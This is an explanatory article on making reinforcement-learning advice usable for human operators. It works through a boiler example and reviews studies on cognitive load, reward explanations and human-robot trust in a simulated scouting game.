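# Explaining reinforcement-learning decisions to human operators: what makes an explanation usable

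## Reinforcement learning and the people who act on its advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns, by trial and feedback, which action to take in each situation. It suits problems where one choice affects the next, such as cooling a data centre, flying a drone or moving hire bikes between docking stations. In many of these settings the system only advises, and an operator has to decide what to do with the advice. An operator is a person who supervises, follows or overrides the system's decisions, and need not know how engineers trained it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain these systems' decisions. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) observe in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that most of the field's methods serve developers, while people without AI training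 need higher-level explanations they can act on.

### States, rewards and values

The state describes the situation in which the system chooses an action. Gajcin and colleagues work with a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme that has only five stations, yet each state has 38 features, including the bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. An action is something the system can do in a state. In this simulation, it can move up to ten bikes from one station to another. After each action the system receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. People write the rule for rewards. The rule in the bike simulation subtracts 100 from the reward for each bike a station is short and 0.01 for each bike the system moves.

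A policy is the rule, learned or computed, that assigns an action to each state. Judging a policy requires considering later rewards as well as the next one. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a state if the system follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, gives the total future reward expected from taking one action now and following the policy afterwards. Bista (2026) begins a list of practical pitfalls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* with confusing reward and value. For example, moving ten bikes at dawn earns a slightly negative reward, but the move can have a high value because it prevents shortages at eight o'clock.

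A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that bears on what comes next. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to find the best policy in such a model, using an equation that defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

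$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy, and R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′. The sum runs over every possible next state, weighting the value of each by its probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 count as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The expression in square brackets is the action value of a, and "max" picks the action with the largest one.

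### A boiler and two numbers

Take a boiler whose water level is high. Closing a valve costs 5 units of lost output for certain. Waiting carries a 10% chance of a shutdown that costs 100 units, and otherwise costs nothing. If the matter ends there, no later values enter the equation and the two action values are:

- close the valve: −5
- wait: 0.10 × (−100) + 0.90 × 0 = −10

The larger number is −5, so the system recommends closing the valve. If the level were still high after waiting without incident, and the operator faced the same choice again, the action value of waiting would also include later losses. In nine cases out of ten, the operator would have to close the valve at the next turn and lose 5 units anyway, so the action value of waiting would drop to −14.5 (without discounting).

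An operator who reads "close −5, wait −10" can correctly tell that closing is better, but not by how much, because the screen doesn't show the units. Doubling every reward would double both values without changing the advice, so the gap between them means nothing without a scale. In the boiler example the units are lost output, but often they are points that a designer made up. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a system to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, with a penalty of 200 for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the map and 2 for each move away from the target. A controller would want to know whether a drop of 40 points in an action value stood for twenty moves in the wrong direction or a one-in-five chance of entering the zone.

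An action value also does not show the risk of shutdown. A certain loss of 10 units, a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 all have an action value of −10, but a plant manager probably would not treat them as equal.

The operator also cannot tell what would change the advice. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of shutdown falls below 5%, because 5% of 100 equals the cost of closing the valve. It also becomes better if a shutdown would cost less than 50 units, or if closing the valve would cost more than 10. An operator is most likely to have an opinion about the first two thresholds, which nobody can work out from −5 and −10 alone.

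Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot that takes the long way round a wall. If the user asks why, "The long way has the higher expected utility" is a true answer, but the user can't act on it. If the explanation mentions that the short way passes close to some stairs, the user can block off the stairs.

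So far the system has had a true reading of the water level. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the true state is hidden, and the system acts on probabilities for the possible states, which it updates with each new observation. Suppose the gauge reads high but has stuck before, and the system estimates a 40% chance that the level is high. If waiting is harmless at a normal level, the chance of a shutdown is now 4%, the action value of waiting is −4, and the advice changes to waiting. The operator sees the same reading as yesterday but gets the opposite recommendation. Murphy notes that most real POMDPs take too much computation to solve exactly, so working systems approximate, and an explanation may have to account for the approximation as well.

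### What there is to read out

What anyone can explain depends heavily on where the 10% comes from. A model-based system holds transition probabilities and computes its policy from them. Usage of "model-based" varies a little. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) applies the term when the transition probabilities are given, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it when an algorithm learns a model of its surroundings and then uses that model. In both cases someone can read "10% chance of shutdown" from the model, though the figure may be wrong.

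A model-free system never stores that figure. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it slightly after every experience. Suppose the estimate for waiting is −10 and each experience closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the outcome. A quiet wait would raise the estimate to −9, while a shutdown would lower it to −19. Nine small steps up balance one large step down, so the estimate hovers around −10. The risk of shutdown affects the estimate but can't be recovered from it.

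Most current systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network. Mehmeti and colleagues trained one that takes six numbers about the aircraft, its target and the no-fly zone, and returns three action values, for turning left five degrees, holding the heading and turning right five degrees. It has two layers of 128 units between input and output, with nearly 18,000 learned weights, for a toy problem with one aircraft. Other methods, such as the one Gajcin and colleagues used for the bikes, train the policy directly and need not have an action value for each alternative.

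### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation explains one decision, such as closing the valve now because waiting risks a shutdown. A global explanation describes how the system behaves across many situations, for example that at present prices it closes the valve whenever the chance of a shutdown passes 5%. A local explanation suits someone with a minute to decide, while a global one suits someone deciding whether to rely on the system next month. Neither replaces the other. Someone could hear correct local explanations of twenty decisions and still predict the next one wrongly.

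Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. He attributes the gap to the field having taken many of its methods from work on classifiers, systems that sort single inputs into categories. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that a method made for classifiers can show which inputs influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term aim or how the system would deal with the consequences.

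Explanations also differ in where they come from. Engineers can build a policy that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, so that the policy itself provides the explanation. Or they can keep an unreadable policy and train a second, simpler model, usually called a surrogate, to imitate it. The weakness of a surrogate is its faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the system computed. For example, a surrogate trained on one winter of boiler decisions might learn the rule "close the valve when the level is above 80%". This rule might match almost every decision in the log because lost output cost about the same all winter. In the first week when closing the valve costs 12 units instead of 5, the system will advise waiting, but the surrogate will still lead the operator to expect advice to close the valve.

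A readable policy avoids this problem but may be less capable. Alabdulkarim and colleagues take a third approach, training extra models alongside the policy. These models estimate how strongly each source of reward influences each state, rather than imitating the policy. The approach is related to reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into parts, one for each kind of reward.

### Operators, designers, auditors

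According to Mehmeti and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes three kinds of explainability by audience: one for developers, one for the people who use the system in operation, and one for governance and maintenance afterwards. These audiences would ask very different questions about the boiler. A developer looking for faults would ask whether −10 is a sound estimate if the system has seen only a handful of shutdowns, and whether 100 units is the right penalty for a shutdown.

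After an accident, an auditor may have to examine advice that a system gave months earlier. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) write in *Interpretable to Whom?* that an auditor needs either a stored record of past decisions and their explanations or a way to regenerate exactly the explanation given at the time. They add that the auditor often needs to rerun the case with altered inputs. Reinforcement learning can make these needs hard to meet, because a system that keeps learning will have changed since it gave the advice.

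Tomsett and colleagues also divide the remaining work between an "operator", who enters data and receives the output, and an "executor", who decides. In a bank, the operator may be a counter clerk and the executor a senior colleague. A driver using a route planner fills both roles, and the person at a boiler's control panel usually does too.

Job titles are at best a rough guide to what explanation someone needs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) instead describe what people know separately from what they need. This fits industrial work well, where someone with thirty years at the boiler may know more about the valve than the system's designer does, but nothing about discount factors. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) goes further and questions making a separate explanation for each audience. A developer and a regulator can study the same plot and disagree about whether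 it explains anything, because they have different questions. The paper proposes a single record of the decision, with a marked answer to each legitimate question.

The argument applies within one job too, because an operator's question changes with the task.

To follow the advice, the operator needs to see that it is based on the current situation, in which the level is high and a shutdown is possible.

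Operators deciding whether to override the advice need to see the assumption about which they have better information than the system. If a fitter has just repaired the drain and the operator now puts the risk at 2%, that correction reverses the advice because the new estimate is below the 5% threshold. A revised estimate of 7% would leave the advice unchanged.

*Predict.* This takes a mental model, a person's own understanding of how the system works. Will it still recommend closing the valve tonight, when lost output costs three times as much? (It will not: closing would cost 15 units, and waiting still 10.)

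When advice looks wrong, operators need to diagnose the cause, which may be a stuck gauge, a poor estimate or a badly chosen reward. All three can produce the same odd recommendation, but each needs a different repair.

A trainee who will one day have to run the boiler with the system switched off needs to learn the trade-off between lost output and risk, not just today's recommendation.

The numbers −5 and −10 alone are enough for an operator who is willing to follow the advice on trust. They are almost no help with the other four tasks, and no help in recognizing when following the advice would be a mistake.

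## Why the full model overwhelms people

Even if −5 and −10 leave out too much, operators who saw everything the system holds would be no better placed to judge its advice, and probably worse. For a model-based system, that means seeing the states, the transition probabilities and the rewards. If the boiler's state consists of three readings (water level, steam pressure and demand), each with ten possible values, there are 1,000 states. With two actions in each state and five possible next states after each action, the model contains 10,000 probabilities. "Too much information" is an accurate description of the trouble but doesn't identify its causes, because several things go wrong at once and fixing one leaves the others.

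### What goes wrong

Operators usually need to compare items to find out what would change the advice, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Experts interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) described AI explanations as "complete information overload", with 30 plots shown to the user at once, which makes 435 pairs.

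Even a small model can be unreadable if its units are unfamiliar. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shutdown ten steps from now, the shutdown carries a penalty of 100 units, and the discount factor is 0.9. Discounting reduces the 100 to about 35, and multiplying by the chance reduces that to 3.5. No event in the plant has a penalty of 3.5 units, since the boiler either shuts down or keeps running, so even an operator with thirty years of experience has nothing to compare the number with. Showing fewer numbers doesn't solve this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) compared several types of explanation for people working with an AI agent and pointed out shortcomings of confidence scores, which are among the shortest explanations possible.

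Chances also compound. A 2% risk of shutdown in each hour looks negligible on every row of a table, but over 24 hours it comes to 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴). Few people can do that sum in their heads, and simply adding up the rows gives 48%. In a real MDP the risk also depends on the state the boiler has reached and on what the operator does there, so the future branches. With three possible outcomes at each step, ten steps make 59,049 different paths. The table contains everything needed to work out the risk by tonight, but the reader has to do the working out. (How to word the answer is a separate problem.)

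The operator also has to find the relevant figure in the full table. At today's prices, the boiler decision depends on one probability, the chance of a shutdown if the operator waits now. It is printed in the same size as the other 9,999, and reading them all at one entry a second would take nearly three hours. Layout can make the search harder. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool for displaying the long written reasoning of language models. Its designers tried a diagram of nodes joined by lines. One expert liked the arrows, but the other participants preferred views with a plain reading order, and the designers dropped the diagram from their main study. In dense material, readers had to trace crossing lines and hunt for their place.

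### Cognitive load and working memory

Educational psychologists describe these difficulties using cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in the 1980s. The theory starts from the fact that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has a small capacity. It groups the demands on working memory by their source.

Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself. Anyone deciding about the boiler has to consider the cost of closing the valve, the chance of a shutdown and the cost of a shutdown together, and no layout can remove that. Someone who knows the plant well has less to work out, so the load is lower for them. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, as when the chance of shutdown is on one screen and its cost on another, or when one cost is in megawatt-hours and the other in points. Germane load is the effort of building lasting understanding.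 An operator who works out why the threshold is 5% will also know that it moves to 12% when closing the valve costs 12 units.

The aim therefore can't be the lowest possible load, because a trainee who puts no effort into an explanation learns nothing from it. This need for effort also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Most studies use the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and a high score could mean either that someone was learning or that they were lost.

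Writing about explanations often cites two estimates of working memory capacity, George Miller's seven items (1956) and Nelson Cowan's four (2001). Both are counts of chunks, where a chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit. A new operator sees a rising level, a slow drain and falling demand as three facts, while an experienced one may see them as one familiar fault. These limits imply that an explanation will fail if the reader must keep more than a handful of unfamiliar things in mind while comparing them. It can still be longer than four lines, because a screen can display the figures while the reader thinks.

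Designers sometimes stretch these numbers further. *Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts a learned policy into a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of goals, conditions and fallback plans, and prunes it towards about four levels based on Cowan's figure. But Cowan counted the items a person can hold in mind, and a tree with four levels and three branches at each node has 40 nodes. The pruning also aims to limit the number of nodes, which is easier to defend, though the right limit would still depend on how many nodes a reader needs at once.

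Short text can take more effort to read than detailed text. In the eye-tracking study *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), people read news articles with notices about the use of AI in writing them. One-line notices raised readers' attentional load and detailed notices lowered it, perhaps because a single line leaves readers with unanswered questions. Participants also said they would give long notices less attention over time, as they do with cookie banners. An operator who sees similar explanations forty times a shift may well do the same.

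### Complete, but not overwhelming

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, considered people who have to correct a learning system as well as understand it. Their advice on explaining such a system comes down to four principles:

- *Be iterative.* People build a mental model over many encounters, so the explanation can arrive in pieces during the work.
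- *Be sound.* Every statement should be true of the system that is actually running. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree breaks this rule.
- *Be complete.* The explanation should leave out nothing important. Describing a model with 10,000 features by its ten most telling ones breaks this rule.
- *Don't overwhelm.* People have to be able to follow the explanation and want to keep reading it.

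Completeness conflicts with brevity because every omission makes an explanation less complete. Soundness does not conflict with brevity in this way, since "The chance of a shutdown is 10%" stays true however much else the screen omits. Completeness is still valuable. In earlier work that Kulesza and colleagues describe, people with the most complete explanations built the best mental models.

One way to avoid overwhelming people is to make the model small enough to show in full. Kulesza and colleagues built a mock email program, EluciDebug, that sorted messages about hockey from messages about baseball by the words they contained. The designers capped the program at 50 words, but started with 10 because the sorting was no better with 50. The program could then display every word it used and that word's weight. Of 77 people with little or no programming experience, 40 worked with these explanations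 for half an hour and could add, remove or reweight words, while 37 could only label messages. The people with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions, and their answers to the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire gave no evidence that they had found the work harder.

Participants also added 34.5 words and removed 8.2 on average, which left them with about 36. That is more than three times as many as the designers had started with, but participants chose these words themselves and added them one at a time. The result supports "be iterative" more than any fixed limit.

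Shrinking the model made it less accurate. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the people with explanations reached 0.85 and those without reached 0.77. When the researchers retrained both groups' programs on every word in the labelled messages, the scores rose to 0.87 for the people with explanations and 0.94 for those without, who had labelled almost four times as many messages. A model small enough to show in full could not make use of much of that labelling. Sorting mail is also an easy case, because counting words doesn't involve future events or probabilities that compound.

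### Explaining reward functions

The reward function is the part of a reinforcement-learning system most like a list of weighted words. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature of the situation by a weight and adds the results. The bike-sharing rule has only two features, missing bikes and moved bikes.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, sorted the ways of explaining a reward function into two families. The first describes the features, by listing all of them with their weights, listing only the most important, or merging several into one broader concept. The second shows behaviour, through the best and worst routes, a selection of important moments, or action values split by kind of reward. They saw three weaknesses in the full list of features and weights. It might have too many features to think about together,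 the features might mean nothing to a person, and a reader might understand every weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They expected describing features to work better in simple settings and showing behaviour in complicated ones.

Earlier experiments had compared fewer kinds of explanation, usually in one setting. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), for example, used a simple strategy game with 124 people. Sanneman and Shah tested a broad range of explanations and varied the number of features in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features rose, people's workload increased and their understanding of the reward declined. Full or nearly full information about the reward also came with higher workload. Yet stating the reward function directly remained effective regardless of the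 number of features, contrary to the prediction that demonstrations would work better in complicated cases. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except the direct statement, and when there were many features, they also came with lower workload and better participant ratings.

So the complete list demanded more effort from people but still informed them, which is a milder failure than "overwhelmed" suggests. That result depends on what the list contained. A reward function with a dozen features takes only a dozen lines, and nobody in these experiments had to read 10,000 transition probabilities. The extra effort also matters more to an operator who has other work to do. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research, Sanneman describes experiments that also varied how many tasks people performed while receiving the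 explanation. Together, the experiments again pointed to a trade-off between complete information and workload, with abstraction as a promising compromise if it suited the setting and the user.

### The information bottleneck

Somebody has to choose the abstractions, and in the 2022 experiments people made them by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had an algorithm do it. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing a description while keeping what helps to predict some chosen quantity. It looks for the grouping Z that maximizes

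$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here X is the full description of the situation, Y is the reward, and Z is the group the explanation puts the situation in. Informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits about the reward that the grouping keeps. Complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits about the situation that it keeps. The parameter β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity.

Suppose the boiler has four equally likely water levels, and waiting earns 0 when the level is low or normal and −10 when it is high or very high. With β at 0.5, the possible groupings compare as follows:

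| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Low with normal, high with very high | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Low with very high, normal with high | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.5 |
| Four separate levels | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

The sensible pairing wins. Listing all four levels doubles the complexity and adds nothing about the reward.

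Bits have a blind spot, however. Change the four rewards to 0, −2, −8 and −10, and both pairings carry one bit about the reward, since each narrows four possible values down to two. Yet one pairing puts 0 with −2, and the other puts 0 with −10. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judged their explanations by distortion, the average squared error of the best guess at the reward for someone who knows only the group:

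$$D(Z;Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{(X,Y)} \big(\hat{Y}(Z(X)) - Y\big)^2$$

The sum runs over every situation and its reward, |Y| is the number of rewards in the sum, and Ŷ is the best guess. With the new rewards, the sensible pairing gives guesses of −1 and −9, each off by 1, so the distortion is 1. The other pairing gives a guess of −5 for everything and a distortion of 17, no better than a single group. Four separate levels reduce the distortion to 0, but most of the benefit comes with the first bit.

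The researchers ran two online experiments to test whether people experience these quantities as understanding and effort. The first used a grid of 25 squares with rewards between −1 and +1. In one version the rewards decreased smoothly with distance from a best square, and in the other they were random. The 51 participants did not see the exact rewards, only a heat map that divided the grid into between one and eight coloured regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by row or column, so that two maps could be equally complex but differ in distortion. Participants ranked squares by importance, drew the best route they could and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

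Understanding fell as distortion rose, with correlations of −0.83 for the rankings and −0.68 for the routes on the random grid, and −0.97 and −0.63 on the smooth grid (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Workload rose with complexity on the random grid, with a correlation of 0.53, but the link was weak and statistically uncertain on the smooth grid. For both grids together, the fitted line started at about 80 points of workload and rose 33.5 points per bit of complexity, so going from one region to four equal ones, an increase of two bits, would add 67 points.

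The second experiment, with 47 people, replaced squares with colours whose reward depended on how blue they were. Rankings again got worse as distortion rose, though less sharply. Complexity was reliably linked with workload only when the researchers pooled the two versions of the colour task, not in either version alone. Distortion had no reliable effect on the routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons: some people found the best route by luck, and the heat map covered a colour chart while the route ran through a different grid, so participants had to carry the information from one picture to the other. That extra step is extraneous load, which is not captured by counting the bits in the explanation.

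The researchers propose that a designer could start from the most workload an operator can handle, find the matching complexity, and then choose the grouping with the least distortion. This requires the true reward function, and exact versions of the method slow down as the number of situations grows. The participants also had no time limit, unlike someone watching a rising water level.

A deeper problem is that distortion depends only on the size of an error, regardless of whether the error changes which action is best. Suppose closing the valve is worth −5. Grouping a situation where waiting is worth −4 with one where it is worth −6 gives a distortion of only 1, but it hides the fact that the operator should wait in the first and close the valve in the second. Grouping −30 with −40 gives a distortion of 25 but does no harm, because the operator should close the valve in both situations.

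### Detail in layers

Everything so far assumes that an explanation arrives all at once, but people may be able to cope with a great deal of detail if it comes in a good order. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) had a robot explain its broad intentions first and add individual steps only where its human partner needed them. They report better performance and lower cognitive load than with two other methods in a scavenger-hunt task. However, they assumed that load rises with the cost of replanning, so their evidence on load is less direct than it sounds.

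*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tests the amount of detail separately from how it is delivered. Thirty-two people read about the data behind a property recommendation system, in summary or in detail, and either all at once or in steps. They then rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and wrote a critique of the system. Detail in steps produced the best critiques, with a workload close to that of the summaries. Detail all at once did not consistently beat a summary. Participants liked the summaries because they were easy, but the summaries didn't help them judge the system better, so asking users which explanation they prefer would have picked the wrong one. Each of the four conditions had only about eight people, and critiquing a property website is very different from running a boiler. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that delivery can matter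 as much as quantity.

Other studies found that the amount of information had little effect in either direction. Zhou (2023), in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, had 42 people carry out a simulated search and rescue with an AI partner that gave more or less detailed explanations. She found no evidence that matching the detail to people's video-gaming expertise improved their experience. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) added 116 highlighted phrases and an average of seven notes per figure to a research paper, and readers reported no significant increase on any of the six NASA-TLX workload scales. The researchers also tested for equivalence and could not establish it, so a modest increase in workload remains possible.

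Layers also add work, because each "more" button is another decision. *A Comparative Study of Static, Scrollytelling, and Chatbot Visualization Onboarding Techniques* (2026), which compared ways of teaching designers to read charts, warns that choosing where to go next may add to the effort people report. Clearer labels on the options might help, but they also clutter the screen.

Under pressure, many people will never open the second layer. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends layers for people on busy or consecutive shifts, but also reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. If the boiler explanation starts with "The system evaluated 1,000 states", those users will miss the 5% threshold. "Close the valve unless you think the risk of shutdown is below 5%" gives a hurried operator something to check, and the other 9,999 probabilities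 can stay hidden until the operator presses a button.

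## Choosing information that settles the operator's decision

"Close the valve unless you think the risk of shutdown is below 5%" works as a first line because the choice depends on that one figure. The easiest way to find such a figure is to start from what the operator can do and work back to the model. The boiler operator can close the valve or wait, so the screen needs to show whatever could move the risk across 5%. It can leave out an accurate pressure reading that only shifts the risk from 10% to 11%, but it has to mention that the gauge may have stuck, because that reverses the advice.

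Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested explanations in a game with an equally simple choice. A person and a simulated robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot first scans each building with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then declares the building safe or dangerous. The person then chooses whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal, and the team has to start the town again. Putting the gear on and taking it off takes about a minute.

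A later version of the game has fixed costs, which make the threshold easy to work out. An injury costs 180 seconds and the gear costs 40. If p is the chance of danger, the gear saves time on average when

$$180\,p > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 22\%$$

The player needs to know whether the next building is above or below 22%. Wearing the gear in every building doesn't avoid the question, because the later version has 15 buildings and a ten-minute limit, and 40 seconds for each building would use up all ten minutes.

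### From model to sentence

The robot cannot observe gunmen or chemicals directly, so it chooses its verdicts with a POMDP. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for six parts of that model. Each template has a gap, which the program fills during the game with a figure it computes or a phrase it picks.

| Part of the POMDP | Example of the content | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
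| Action | The doctor's office is safe | Follow the advice |
| Belief about the hidden state | 67% confidence in that verdict | Decide how far to rely on it |
| Outcome probability | 33% chance of injury without gear | Compare the risk with the threshold |
| Observation | The weapons sensor has found traces of chemicals | Check one source against another |
| Sensor reliability | The camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time | Judge what a clear picture is worth |
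| Reward | The gear will slow you down a little | See which aims conflict |

To fill the gap in the outcome sentence, the program weighs each possible state by its probability:

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear})$$

Here b(s) is the robot's current probability for state s. In the game, danger always injures an unprotected person, so a 33% chance of danger is also a 33% chance of injury, and the belief sentence would work as well as the outcome sentence. But in the boiler example, with the doubtful gauge, a 40% chance of a high level meant a 4% chance of a shutdown. An operator who saw only "40%" might compare it with the 5% threshold and close the valve unnecessarily. The outcome sentence is safer to show when a hidden state leads to harm only some of the time.

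The reward sentence leaves out more. The program keeps separate expected rewards for the person's health and for time, and picks a stock phrase for each based on whether the value is positive or negative. The phrase omits the size of the value, so the player learns that the gear takes time but not whether it is worth it.

### The scouting experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 202 of them. Each person played three missions with one of two robots. The reliable robot was always right, while the unreliable one had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never declared a safe building dangerous. A companion paper on overlapping data, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* by Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), reports that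 the unreliable robot was wrong about 16.7% of buildings.

The researchers combined each robot with four kinds of message. One gave only the verdict. The others added readings from the weapons sensor and camera, readings from those two and the microphone, or a confidence figure such as 78%. Everyone found out on entering a building whether the robot had been right. The results with the unreliable robot were:

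| Message | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Decisions that followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Verdict and three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Verdict and confidence figure | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% |

A correct decision meant wearing the gear in a dangerous building and leaving it off in a safe one. Someone who always obeyed the robot would have been right in about 83% of cases. People who saw only the verdict, or the verdict with two readings, did worse than that. They knew the robot made mistakes but not which verdicts were mistaken, so they overrode good advice as well as bad. People with three readings or a confidence figure did better than they would have by always obeying the robot.

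Both useful messages did better than both of the others on missions and on correct decisions, and the differences were statistically significant. The drop from 52.2% to 43.0% was not significant, so the experiment shows only that two readings didn't help, not that they did harm. The difference between three readings and the confidence figure was not significant either.

With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference to mission success, correct decisions, trust or self-reported understanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never caught the robot in a mistake had no reason to study its messages. But the companion paper's figures are consistent with a moderate benefit. Mission success was 77.4% with the verdict alone, 91.7% with three readings and 94.7% with a confidence figure. Correct decisions were slightly less common with the confidence figure (87.8%)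 than with the verdict alone (93.4%), possibly because a figure well below 100% led some people to doubt correct advice. The groups had only 21 to 30 people each, so chance could explain either pattern.

### Why two readings were not enough

The two-sensor message was in clear, plain English, but it failed because the camera's part of it could not change what a sensible person would do. If 30 of 100 buildings have gunmen inside and the camera detects none of them, it reports "no gunmen" at all 100. The chance of danger after reading the message is still 30%. That is above 22%, so the player should wear the gear every time, with or without the message. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation: people could work out that the camera was broken and still not know whether to put on the gear.

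An added microphone picks up suspicious talk in 24 of the 30 buildings with gunmen and in 7 of the other 70. If it does, the chance of danger is 24 out of 31, or 77%. If it doesn't, the chance is 6 out of 69, or 9%. The two chances fall on opposite sides of 22%, so the microphone settles the choice.

The confidence figure helped in a similar way. The robot's confidence dropped when the broken camera's reading conflicted with another sensor's, which happened on the buildings where the verdict was wrong. A player could learn a rule such as ignoring any verdict with less than 75% confidence, without knowing anything about cameras.

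The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations themselves. The researchers ran the verdict-only and two-sensor conditions first, with 30 people in each, and added the other two in a second round, with 25 in each, after the two-sensor text had failed, so they could not randomly assign people across the rounds. The microphone also provided extra evidence, so the three-sensor group knew more about each building as well as about the robot. In the second round, the researchers also shortened the text by cutting the sentences that recommended the gear and mentioned its cost.

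Dropout may also have affected the results. All 18 people with incomplete data were in conditions with explanations, so those who remained may have been the more patient readers. Eighteen out of about 160 people in those conditions are probably too few to explain the rise from 43% to 94%, but the other changes all happened together and nobody has separated their effects.

### Confidence without diagnosis

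People who saw the confidence figure rated their understanding of the unreliable robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for those who saw three readings and 3.66 for those who saw only the verdict. Yet a confidence figure does not show how the robot reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues call this result concerning, because a player who had seen only "78%" could not have told a repair crew to look at the camera.

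The 2016 study relied on people's own reports of understanding. In a follow-up, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) also tested understanding by asking players which parts of the robot needed repair. Sixty-one students at an American military college each played eight missions of 15 buildings, half of them with a confidence figure and half without. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission.

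| | Verdict only | With confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (out of 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

By a rough calculation from the first two rows, the figure made people much better at deciding when to follow the robot's advice. Without it, they overrode the robot about 11% of the time, and their accuracy was 11 points below the robot's own 80%, so nearly every override must have been a mistake. With it, they caught about two-thirds of the robot's errors and wrongly overrode about a tenth of its correct verdicts.

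The last two rows show that people felt they understood the robot better but were worse at finding its fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that players with a figure relied on it and stopped thinking about where the verdicts came from, while players without one had to work out what was wrong.

Ratings can also rise simply because the task went well. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues reanalyzed data from 105 people who had worked with the unreliable robot. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how often people decided correctly, but at only 0.28 with how often they followed the robot. The most trusting people were those who ignored a wrong verdict and then followed the next, correct one.

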